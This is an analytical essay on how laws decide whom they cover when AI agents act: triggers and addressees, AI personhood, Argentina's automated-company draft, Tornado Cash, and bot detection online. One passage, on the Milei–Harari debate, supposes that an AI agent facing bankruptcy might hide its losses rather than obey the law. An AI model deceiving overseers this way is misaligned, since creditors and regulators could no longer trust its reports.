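# Category-based and function-based rules for autonomous AI agents

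## How a rule decides whom it covers

Laws, contracts and company policies need a way to determine which people, things and events they cover. Many cover an entity because of what it is. For example, a human being may vote, and a company must file accounts. Others cover an entity because of what it does or can do, so anyone who carries passengers for money needs a licence. The choice between these approaches mattered less when humans did nearly everything that rules concern, either for themselves or for companies. It matters more with AI agents, which can do much of a human clerk's work without being human. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, an account or a wallet. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal.

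Most of what agents do is still office work at a computer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions sampled, while customer service, sales, finance and online commerce made up a few per cent each. People who say that agents "act independently" may mean that humans approve fewer of the steps. In Anthropic's coding agent, newer users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so fewer approvals need not mean less supervision. People may also mean that agents take on longer tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that its agents now finish, without human help, 46%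 of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, warns that task length of this kind measures difficulty, and that the agent itself usually works several times faster. Or people may mean that agents take instructions from other agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a 28.7-hour run in which one lead agent divided a mathematical proof among 999 helpers with no researcher steering, although a separate program checked every command before it ran.

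### Trigger, addressee and consequence

Suppose a bank receives four instructions to transfer $5,000, all with valid credentials. A woman pays her builder through the bank's app. A clerk whose employer lets her settle invoices on her own authority pays a supplier. A fixed script that a programmer at the clerk's company wrote years ago sends the month's rent to the landlord. An AI agent with access to the company's inbox and bank login, and a standing instruction to keep suppliers paid, reads an invoice, judges it genuine and pays it.

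In the narrow sense used in Legal Theory Lexicon's *Rules, Standards, and Principles* (2004), a rule defines "a triggering condition and a consequence". The trigger is the fact that makes the rule apply, and the consequence is what follows, such as a duty to check something. A rule also has an addressee, whoever must comply. The addressee is easy to overlook because the same person often meets the trigger and has to comply, as when a driver who speeds pays the fine.

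The thing that triggers a rule can be different from the rule's addressee, the party that must comply, and in AI regulation it usually is. SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes its trigger as a property of an AI model, whose training had to take more than 10^26 computing operations. (A later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million.) The addressee was the company that developed the model, which would have had to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care against mass casualties and similar harms.

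When software meets a rule's trigger, the law has to treat the software's act as the act of a person, because software is not a legal person and cannot pay a fine. This step is called attribution. It seldom needs much thought in ordinary regulation. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), regulated organisations act through employees, who answer to the employer and sometimes to the regulator as well. An AI system that makes a decision and carries it out without human intervention can break that link between control and responsibility, and attribution is needed to restore it. Attribution is easy for the rent script, since a programmer chose the payee, the amount and the date. It is harder for the invoice that the agent paid, because nobody at the company chose the payee.

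### What an entity is, what it does, what it can do

A category-based rule applies to an entity because of what it is, such as a natural person (the law's name for a human being), a company or software. A function-based rule applies to an entity because of what it does or can do, so what triggers a function-based rule can be either an activity or a capability. An activity trigger is met once someone or something has done the activity, as when a licensing law applies to whoever transmits money. A capability trigger requires only the ability, as when an AI developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards for a model that could help build a weapon, whether or not anyone has used it for that.

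Few real rules are purely category-based or purely function-based. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for what they call entity-based regulation of AI, in contrast to regulation of models or of uses, and their sample statute covers any "individual or entity" that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The addressee is an organisation, and the duties apply to it as a whole. But the trigger is an activity, spending on a certain kind of research, so a charity or a carmaker that spent the money would be covered too. Because a rule called entity-based can have an activity trigger, it helps to examine trigger and addressee separately before accepting the label.

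The EU's AI Act of 2024 mixes categories and functions in a more complicated way. Its basic definition combines a category, "machine-based system", with a function, working out from inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Act does not define "agent", but that an agent meets every element of the definition of an AI system. Most of the Act's substantive duties depend on a further condition. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that a system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Intended use is an unusual kind of function because it is settled before the system has done anything. This works tolerably for software that does one job, but an agent that handles many kinds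 of task may end up operating in a listed area that its provider never had in mind.

Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, object that the Act classifies systems by what they do rather than what they are, so that a companion robot for a grieving child and a video recommender fall in the same risk tier. They would classify the entity first, in three tiers that run from industrial robot arms to deeply embedded systems with a qualified form of legal personhood. But they would assign the tiers by measuring such things as the share of decisions a system makes without a human and how much people come to depend on it. A cleaning robot could then change tier by becoming an old person's main companion, with no change to its specifications. Their classification is therefore based on function, although they describe it as a classification of kinds. Their objection still has some force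 against rules that consider only intended use, because those rules would treat this robot as a floor cleaner, as its maker intended.

### Four wordings for one transfer

Suppose now that a legislature worries about large payments that go to fraudsters, and considers four rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Woman | Clerk | Script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-person rule: a natural person who starts a transfer of $5,000 or more must first confirm the payee's details | Category | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
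| Software rule: if software starts a transfer of $5,000 or more, the account holder must first approve it | Category | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Bank rule: a bank must confirm the payee's details before it completes any transfer of $5,000 or more | Activity | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Delegation rule: an account holder must set a daily limit for any other person or program with the power to choose payees and send $5,000 alone | Capability | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

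Strictly speaking, the natural-person rule and the software rule are mixtures, because each also requires a transfer. They count as category-based because the four transfers differ only in category.

Treating the agent's payment as the company's own act is not enough for the natural-person rule to apply, because a company is a legal person (an entity that can hold rights and duties in its own name), not a natural one. A court would still have to pick out a human, perhaps the manager who switched the agent on, and hold that this person "started" a payment they knew nothing about.

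The software rule groups the script with the agent, although the script is the most predictable payer of the four and the agent can fall for a forged invoice much as the clerk can. It is also unclear whether the rule covers the woman, since her app is software too. Presumably she starts the transfer and the app passes it on, but then the answer depends mostly on what counts as starting a transfer.

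The bank rule follows a common design in which a category determines who must comply (only banks) and an activity determines when. The bank doesn't have to find out what sent the instruction, but it does have to check the same landlord every month.

Unlike the other rules, the delegation rule applies from the day the company gives the agent its bank login, before any money moves. It covers the clerk for the same reason. It does not cover the script, because the script cannot choose a payee. If the company later replaces the script with an agent that uses the same credentials, the rule begins to apply, even though the bank's records may not show the change.

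### Proxies and misfit

Each of the four rules is triggered by a fact that is easier to observe than the actual concern, a payment to a fraudster. In the standard account of why rules work this way, *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) says that a rule's trigger is a generalisation that fits the rule's justification only roughly. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen rests on the idea that only responsible people should drive, and it uses age as a proxy for responsibility because age is easy to measure. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars the careful fifteen-year-old, and under-inclusive because it does not bar the reckless adult.

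Schauer argues that an official who ignored a rule whenever it misfired would be deciding each case on its merits, with only a rule of thumb. A rule exists to the extent that officials follow it even where it fits badly. He also notes that extending a rule to new cases seems to assert more authority than making an exception to it. Letting a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign seems a modest step, while using the same sign to turn away bears and pigs seems a larger one. Schauer warns that this impression depends on one's view of official power. If it is right, a judge would find it harder to stretch the natural-person rule to cover the agent than to make an exception to a rule that already covered it.

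Training compute, the trigger in SB 1047, is the best-known proxy in AI regulation. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, notes that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that for a given type of model it correlates strongly with capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the correlation has weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A threshold that misses such a model is under-inclusive. It will also become over-inclusive as computing gets cheaper and models far from the frontier cross it. Measuring compute also gets harder, since someone must decide whether a failed training run counts.

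A legislature can let officials change a compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its thresholds, while SB 53, a later Californian law, requires only an annual reassessment. Updating a threshold helps when it was set at the wrong level, but helps less when compute is no longer a good indicator of a model's ability.

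### Precise wording and neutral wording

Lawyers' distinction between rules and standards looks similar to this one but is independent of it. Rules are worded precisely, while standards are worded openly. Legal Theory Lexicon illustrates the difference with a dispute between two American judges about drivers at an unguarded railway crossing. Oliver Wendell Holmes would have required the driver to stop and look, while Benjamin Cardozo would have required reasonable caution. Both requirements apply to the same drivers because of the same activity. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction for AI developers between a principle that frontier systems "should be safe and secure" and a specific rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. A category can be precise ("aged 35 or over") or open ("an adult"), and so can an activity. If the bank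 rule told banks to take reasonable care over large transfers, it would become a standard, but an activity would still trigger it.

Technology neutrality, as a drafting policy, means not naming a technology in the law. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, found that the slogan has several possible meanings, but in this sense it is easy to distinguish from function-based drafting. The natural-person rule names no technology, yet it covers no AI agents. A rule for "whoever sends money by telegraph" is function-based because an activity triggers it, but it names a technology. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued that neutral drafting may secure fair treatment for the technologies that exist when a statute passes, but that it fails once technology changes. On that view, a legislature needs institutions that keep revisiting the law, because careful wording alone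 cannot provide lasting coverage.

### Four tests for a robust rule

A rule is robust here if it keeps working when the actor is an agent under little human direction. It has to pass four tests.

- Its trigger can be checked: a bank can read the amount off a payment instruction, but cannot read off whether a script or an agent wrote it.
- Its trigger is costly to avoid: a customer escapes a $5,000 threshold for almost nothing by sending $2,500 twice, unless the bank must add linked payments together.
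- It still sorts cases correctly as agents improve: an exemption for software "because it only repeats fixed instructions" suits the rent script and would wave through the agent that reads invoices.
- It leaves someone who can be held to answer: a fine on the agent falls on nobody, while a fine on the company that gave it the login falls on the company.

The tests can conflict. A trigger based directly on a model's dangerous properties would sort cases better than one based on training compute. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such properties are hard to establish, especially during training, and that developers would have a reason not to look for them if their duties began when they found one.

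## Persons and software in law

The legal category that matters most to AI agents is "person". Humans are natural persons, and become persons at birth without having to apply or qualify. The term "legal person" could literally include humans, since they hold rights and duties in their own names, but lawyers mostly use it for companies, foundations, states and other entities that a law has made persons. An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so it cannot legally own the money in a wallet it controls or be sued over a payment it made.

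### A bundle of rights and duties

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, follows the legal philosopher Visa Kurki in treating personhood as a bundle of rights, duties and capacities that a legislature can combine in different ways, rather than a single property that an entity has or lacks. Different entities already hold different parts of the bundle.

| | Can own property | Can make binding contracts | Can be a defendant | Can go to prison |
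|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small child | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ship | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI agent | No | No | No | No |

The table includes the ship because of an old device in maritime law. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) describes how a court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against the vessel itself. If the owner does not come forward to pay, the court can sell the ship and give the claimant the money. This helped claimants because shipowners were often foreign or hidden behind other companies, while the ship was in the harbour. Nobody thinks the ship is conscious or has promised anything.

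Brensing also separates legal agency from moral status. An entity has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. Animals may have moral status even though they can't sign a lease, and companies can sign leases without having moral status. So a view about whether AI agents feel anything does not by itself settle whether they should be able to own property or appear in court.

### Two powers reserved to humans

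Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every company director to be a natural person, meaning a human, and the United Kingdom requires at least one. In Argentina, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, liability falls on directors, who may be humans or legal persons.

A human director owes the company duties of care and loyalty. A court can order a director who breaches them to pay compensation and, in serious cases, can ban that person from running companies. Requiring directors to be natural persons therefore gives shareholders and creditors someone with savings and a reputation to lose, but it does not ensure that this person makes the decisions. A director could follow an agent's advice on every vote, and the minutes would look the same. As agents improve, the requirement becomes a less reliable indication of who is running the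 company, but it still keeps a person accountable for what the company does.

US copyright law reserves authorship to humans for a different reason. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", and listed the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The judges read the Copyright Act as a whole as "making humanity a necessary condition for authorship", a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Many of the Act's provisions make little sense if the author is a machine. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and can pass to the author's widow or children.

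On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the ruling in place, but the Court could still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). The appeals court had also left open whether the Constitution itself requires a human author and whether Thaler could count as the author because he had built and used the machine. It did not decide the second question because he had given up that argument before the Copyright Office.

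Defenders of the human-authorship rule usually argue that exclusive rights give people an incentive to create, which software doesn't need. The rule requires that a human make the work, but the copyright holder need not be human, since a company can count in law as the author of what its employees make. The requirement is easy to satisfy on paper. Thaler lost because he named the machine as the author, but an applicant who took the same picture from the same system and gave only their own name might well have obtained a registration. The Copyright Office asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material but relies on them to do so. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the decision in principle but expects it to have little practical effect.

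### The argument from answerability

With most powers the concern is less about whom to reward than about who answers when something goes wrong. The argument for reserving these powers to persons has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When an act causes harm, someone must be answerable for it.
2. Claimants can sue, regulators can fine and courts can jail only persons.
3. So powers such as running a company or holding a bank account should belong only to persons.

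"Answerable" covers several aims, and one can be met without the others. The victim wants compensation, regulators want to discourage the next offender, and many people want someone to blame. Compensation does not always require a culprit. New Zealand has paid accident victims from a public scheme since 1974, whether or not anyone was at fault. The premise seems right for deterrence, which requires someone whose behaviour can change.

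It may still be hard to find a suitable person to hold responsible. Brensing uses the philosophers' term "responsibility gaps" for harmful acts by AI systems that nobody can clearly attribute to a person. One example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and American share prices collapsed for some minutes. The example is imperfect because American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders. The legal scholar Noam Kolt would require that every agent always have an identifiable human principal who is responsible for it. Brensing replies that such responsibility becomes merely formal once the principal no longer makes the decisions.

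But formal responsibility is common and useful. Employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, including those no manager ordered or foresaw. This compensates victims and gives employers a reason to supervise. Brensing's objection is more persuasive about blame, because it seems unfair to condemn a shopkeeper for a fraud that the shop's agent devised on its own.

The premise that only persons can be sued is partly true by definition. To let claimants sue an entity in its own name is to give it one part of the personhood bundle, and a legislature could do that for agents as maritime law did for ships. The harder question is whether suing an agent would achieve anything. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, examines agents whose actions nobody can usefully trace to an accountable person or organisation, and asks whether the threat of losing money could make them behave.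 Three conditions would have to hold:

- The agent must persist between the act and the penalty.
- It must value money.
- Courts must be able to find and seize what it has.

Persistence is the most awkward of these. An agent is, roughly, a script that calls an AI model again and again. One script can call several models, many scripts can call the same model, and each run may have different memories, so it is unclear which of these a court would be fining. One proposal is to register an "algorithmic corporation" and attach rights and penalties to its cryptographic key, which gives courts a stable target. Pearson points out that the thing that decides and the thing that pays could still be different, and penalties would do little to deter an agent that can drop one key and pick up another. Liability also deters someone only up to the value of the assets they could lose, which the economist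 Steven Shavell calls the "judgment-proof problem", so a $10 million claim against an agent with $500 deters no more than a $500 claim.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in June 2026 about Milei's proposal for companies run by AI. In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), Milei accuses Harari of holding both that an AI will be reckless because nobody can imprison it and that it will do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would amount to death. Milei replies that if bankruptcy is death, AI companies should be more cautious than human executives. But an agent that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy might hide its losses instead of obeying the law. Both arguments also assume that the agent ends with its company, but the same model could immediately start running a new one.

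The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. If only persons can answer for harm, a legislature needs a person to answer for each act, but that person doesn't have to be the one who acts. The company in the earlier example could let its agent pay invoices as long as the company has to cover any loss. The answerability argument is therefore a good reason to make persons a rule's addressees, but a weaker reason to make personhood its trigger.

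Being a legal person is not enough to make someone answerable. Pearson describes an agent formally controlled by a shell company that anyone can trace but that has no money to satisfy a claim. An agent could also pay a human to open an account in the human's name. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that required only a person, but the victim would recover nothing from the shell company and perhaps little from the human.

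### Hiding behind software

Critics of AI personhood worry that people would use it to avoid answering for their own decisions. Ning and Ding trace the phrase "responsibility laundering" to Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who warned that humans could shield themselves behind autonomous proxies.

Suppose an investor puts $1,000 into a business that keeps accounts for small shops, and an agent does all the work. The agent misreads a tax rule, and its customers face $400,000 in penalties. If the agent were a legal person liable for its own errors, the customers could claim only the $1,000. Limited liability already has a similar effect, because shareholders in an ordinary company normally lose only what they put in. In an ordinary company, however, a negligent accountant may also be personally liable, and prosecutors can charge a dishonest one. Replacing the staff with an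 agent removes these defendants, and making the agent a legal person could also let the investor argue that the error was the agent's alone.

Several American states have legislated against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 statute denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies to grant personhood to AI, bodies of water, plants and much else, or to recognise it in them. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and animals as about software. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of "person" in 2023. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 deals only with AI. It would deny AI systems personhood, bar them from owning property or serving as company directors, and hold people such as their owners and users responsible for harm the systems cause.

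The Ohio bill addresses the worry about liability laundering more directly than the Idaho and Utah statutes do. Those statutes prohibit legal personhood for AI, which American courts had not granted, and leave open who pays when an agent causes harm. They do block one route by which owners might escape liability, but they also hinder more limited measures. A later legislature that wanted to allow lawsuits against ownerless agents, as the law does against ships, might first have to amend the ban.

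### Personhood granted piece by piece

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think that asking whether an AI "is" a person is unproductive. They propose asking which rights and duties would be useful to attach to which systems. They draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that communities often split ownership into parts, so that someone may use land without being allowed to sell it. Personhood could be split in the same way to allow "sanctionability without suffrage", where a court could penalise an agent that has no vote and no claim to welfare.

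Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. It then causes harm, and no responsible person can be found. Under their proposal, a court could proceed against the agent as it would against a ship, by seizing its working capital or "arresting" its software. The agent would have to be what they call addressable, meaning that people can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. Registration with an authority or a cryptographic identity could make it addressable.

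The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of struggle by local Māori, who regard it as an ancestor. This status mainly created duties owed to the river. An ownerless AI agent would instead need duties that it owes to others. On the bundle view of personhood, a legislature could impose either kind of duty without the other.

Agents differ from ships in ways that weaken the comparison. A ship is valuable, hard to copy and slow to leave port, whereas an agent's software may exist on many machines, and seizing one copy need not stop the others. Arresting a ship also works largely because it puts pressure on an owner who wants it back. If an agent has no owner, there is nobody to pressure, so enforcement depends on reaching its assets, which may be in a cryptocurrency wallet that the court cannot open. Still, ownerless agents are a difficulty for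 people who would reserve all powers and duties to existing persons. They can prohibit such agents, but the prohibition does not provide a defendant when an agent runs despite it.

Brensing, an independent researcher at the AGI Rights Project, proposes a more conventional structure. Each AI system would operate through a company that has a fixed purpose and could own assets, sign contracts and appear in court. A holding company controlled by humans would own that company, bear ultimate liability and be able to reverse the arrangement. A pilot using limited companies in the EU is in preparation.

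This plan avoids the problem of finding a defendant, because the holding company is one from the start. It also makes the AI's personhood less important than the article's title suggests, since the companies are the legal persons. The plan depends on humans really controlling the holding company, although Brensing's argument for it starts from the prospect that human control will become nominal. The plan seems most useful while agents make most of a business's decisions but humans can still close it down.

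### Companies run by agents

A ban on AI personhood doesn't prevent an agent from running a company, because the company is already a person. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the mid-2010s that American law might allow this with no humans involved at all. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, whose members can arrange its affairs largely as they like in an operating agreement:

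1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the LLC to do whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The human withdraws and leaves an LLC with no members.

Under the uniform act that many states follow, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern's argument depends on reading this rule as a default that the operating agreement can override. If the agreement can override it, the software has most of what personhood offers in business without being a person. It can own property and make contracts through the company, and claimants can sue the company.

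The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that they do not permit a company to last without members. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the possibility more seriously and wanted legislatures to rule it out. According to Brensing, LoPucki was concerned that such entities would help people evade responsibility, make crime easier and weaken democratic control. Brensing adds that later rules requiring companies to report their human owners address part of the problem. The US Treasury, however, exempted domestic companies from these rules in March 2025.

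Argentina's government wants to permit companies that are openly run by AI agents. Its draft companies law of May 2026, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), would replace a law from 1972. Article 14 defines an "automated company" as one that carries on its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for ordinary operation. This new category is therefore defined by function, that is, by how the company does its work. The company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable with its own assets for harm that its agents cause.

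The news agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), describes the bill as giving legal personality to AI. The May draft, however, gives personality to the company, as existing law does, and its first article requires one or more persons to commit contributions. The draft also lets courts disregard the company's separate personality if someone uses it to break the law or frustrate others' rights. Courts don't need proof of fraudulent intent to do this, but they must apply the power restrictively.

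The draft's most autonomous form is modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs itself through rules written in blockchain code. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reported that even this form needs several humans. A human representative has to sign whatever requires a person's signature, and a human promoter has unlimited liability for the obligations the organisation takes on when it is formed. It also needs a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply.

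Milei supports automated companies because, he says, claimants are better off with a company whose assets they can reach than with software that has no legal form. They are better off than with an ownerless agent, but worse off than with an agent whose principal has unlimited liability. The comparison also depends on how much the company owns, and Article 14 sets no minimum. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, Harari warned more broadly that legal status would give non-human agents an all-purpose key to financial, economic and political systems.

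In August the government made a concession. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, said that an automated company's governing body would have to include at least one person able to control the automated systems, as El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported. She spoke of "physical" people who would be responsible, but also said that a legal person would be enough. If the responsible person can be a company, that company might itself be automated. Unless the law requires a natural person somewhere in the chain, a claimant could then go from one company to the next without reaching a human. The proposal was still a bill in late September, when experts told EFE that it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

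### Code that nobody owns

An agent-run company at least has a name, assets and a registered address. Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, showed what can happen when a rule depends on ownership and its target has no owner. Users deposit coins into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which breaks the public link between deposit and withdrawal. The mixer uses smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that run automatically when someone sends them the right input. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change the main contracts, and after that nobody could alter them, switch them off or keep anyone from using them.

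North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added the service and its smart-contract addresses to its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use them. Six users sued. The sanctions rested mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The government therefore had to show that there was a foreign person, that there was property, and that the person had an interest in it.

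According to *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, by the law firm BCLP, the trial court held that Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could list, that the smart contracts were property, and that the DAO behind the service had an interest in them because they brought it revenue. The court deferred heavily to OFAC's own definition of property.

In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit reversed in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. It refused to defer to OFAC because the Supreme Court had ruled earlier that year that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. It then gave "property" its ordinary meaning of something a person can own. Ownership involves being able to exclude others, and no one could exclude anybody from the unchangeable contracts, as Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains. Even under sanctions,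 the code kept running for anyone who called it, including the North Koreans.

OFAC's own definition of property included contracts and services, so the judges also considered whether the code was either. They held that a smart contract of this kind is not a contract, because a contract needs at least two parties and these "have only one party in play", according to the ruling as quoted by the law blog Inverse Condemnation. The code was not a service either, but a tool that people could use without anyone performing work for them. The Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Treasury Department’s Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* notes that the court did not need to decide the other two points, because the government had failed to show property. The appeal therefore left undecided whether Tornado Cash was a "person" with an "interest". The judges recognised that the technology had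 real dangers, but left it to Congress to update the 1977 statute.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025 and then argued that the lawsuit no longer had a purpose. The trial court nevertheless ruled in April that the listing had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it. Sanctions on the hackers were unaffected. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash co-founder, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, an offense that depends on the activity carried out. The jury could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

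The *Van Loon* decision gives developers a reason to give up control of their code. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes code that its operators can still update or disconnect from code that nobody can alter. Only the unalterable kind escaped sanctions in *Van Loon*. However, a developer who gives up control can no longer repair a bug that lets thieves empty the pool. The developers most willing to accept that risk may be those with the most to fear from sanctions.

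An AI agent that ran on such code and controlled its own wallet would raise the questions the appeals court left undecided. Its coins would probably count as property, because whoever holds the key can keep others from spending them. The government would then have to show that a foreign person had an interest in them. That might be simple if the agent had a principal abroad, but if it had none, the government would have no person to connect the coins to, since the agent is not a person and cannot own them.

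## Telling people from software online

A website that wants to admit only people has a second or two to decide whether a visitor is a person. The only evidence is the browser's requests and perhaps a record of typing, scrolling and mouse movements. A category-based rule such as "no bots" therefore works online only to the extent that this evidence distinguishes people from software.

Sites have ordinary reasons to want such a rule. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) point out that programs can create fake accounts, post spam and copy protected content. But whether a visitor is software has always been only a rough guide to whether it causes trouble. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) cite a count that put bots at 51% of web traffic in 2024, and many of those bots did useful work such as indexing pages for search engines. AI agents make the guide less reliable, because an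 agent that reorders someone's printer ink is doing what a customer would otherwise do.

The operator of a site that checks for humans might be checking whether a person is behind the visit, whether that person is present now, or whether they approved this particular action. If someone tells an agent to keep the printer in ink and goes to bed, and the agent orders ink at 3 a.m., a person is behind the visit but isn't present. Whether they approved the order depends on what they told the agent.

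| Signal | What the site checks | Human exists | Human is present | Human approved this act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification puzzle | Can the visitor do a small task meant to be hard for software? | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | No |
| Behavioural detection | Do the typing, scrolling and mouse movements look human? | Some evidence | Some evidence | No |
| Signed agent traffic | Does the request come from the holder of a known cryptographic key? | No | No | No |
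| Personhood credential | Does the visitor control a credential that an issuer gave to one human? | Yes, when issued | No | No |
| Confirmation of one act | Did someone unlock a device to approve, say, a $40 order? | Usually | Usually | Yes, if they read it |

Only the user's confirmation is direct evidence of approval, but an agent that stops to ask for it at every step saves the user little work. Payment companies are therefore developing mandates, which record the user's approval in advance.

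### Puzzles and behaviour

The usual verification puzzle is the CAPTCHA, which began as distorted text that visitors had to type out. Song and colleagues built ten kinds, including jigsaw pieces to slide into place and icons to click in order, and tested eight AI models on them as agents. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74%, GPT-5.4 70% and the weakest model 9%. Opus 4.6 read all the distorted text correctly but got only 55.5% of the icon sequences right. Scores fell on cluttered pages, and fell further when agents also had to produce a plausible record of clicks and drags for an answer to count. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

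People fail these puzzles too. Searles and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), tested 1,400 people and found that they typed distorted text correctly only 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the setting. A text puzzle may therefore now block more people than agents. Even a puzzle that no agent could solve would show only that a human was there for a few seconds, because some agents hand control to the user when a puzzle appears and then continue the task.

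Behavioural detection tells software from people by how a visitor uses the page. Wang and colleagues built a test website where seven browsing agents and 56 undergraduates booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 visits. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the visitors apart. Technical details of the browser helped little when several agents shared them, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the humans and from one another. In a comparison with bot detection sold by Cloudflare, a large internet-security company, the classifier caught all seven agents and Cloudflare's system caught one.

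Fifty-six students from one university are a narrow sample, though. Someone who dictates text, or who navigates a page by keyboard because they can't use a mouse, might look more like an agent than any of those students did. Wang and colleagues also warn that future agents may behave more like humans. The quirks that distinguish agents from people today come from how developers built those agents, and future agents need not have them.

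### Who gets blocked by mistake

A detector that seems very accurate can still block many people. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 visits, 50 by agents and 950 by people. Its detector catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people.

- Agents blocked: 99% of 50, or about 50.
- People blocked: 1% of 950, or about 10.

So about 10 of the roughly 60 blocked visitors, or one in six, are human. If only 5 of the 1,000 visits came from agents, the same detector would block about 5 agents and 10 people, so two-thirds of the blocked visitors would be human. If agents made half the visits, 1% of the blocked visitors would be human.

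The harm from mistaking a person for software depends on what the site does next. An extra puzzle takes the person ten seconds, but if the site closes their account, they may lose their order history and a gift-card balance. A site can reasonably use a detector to decide who gets a puzzle but not to decide whose account to close.

### Signed agents and certified humans

A site can ask visitors to prove something about themselves instead of guessing from their behaviour. Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, lets software do this. An agent's operator publishes a public key, the agent signs part of each request with the matching private key, and the site checks the signature. The signature is much harder to forge than the traditional "user-agent string", a line of text in which a browser names itself. Proposals known as Know Your Agent would add information about the agent's principal.

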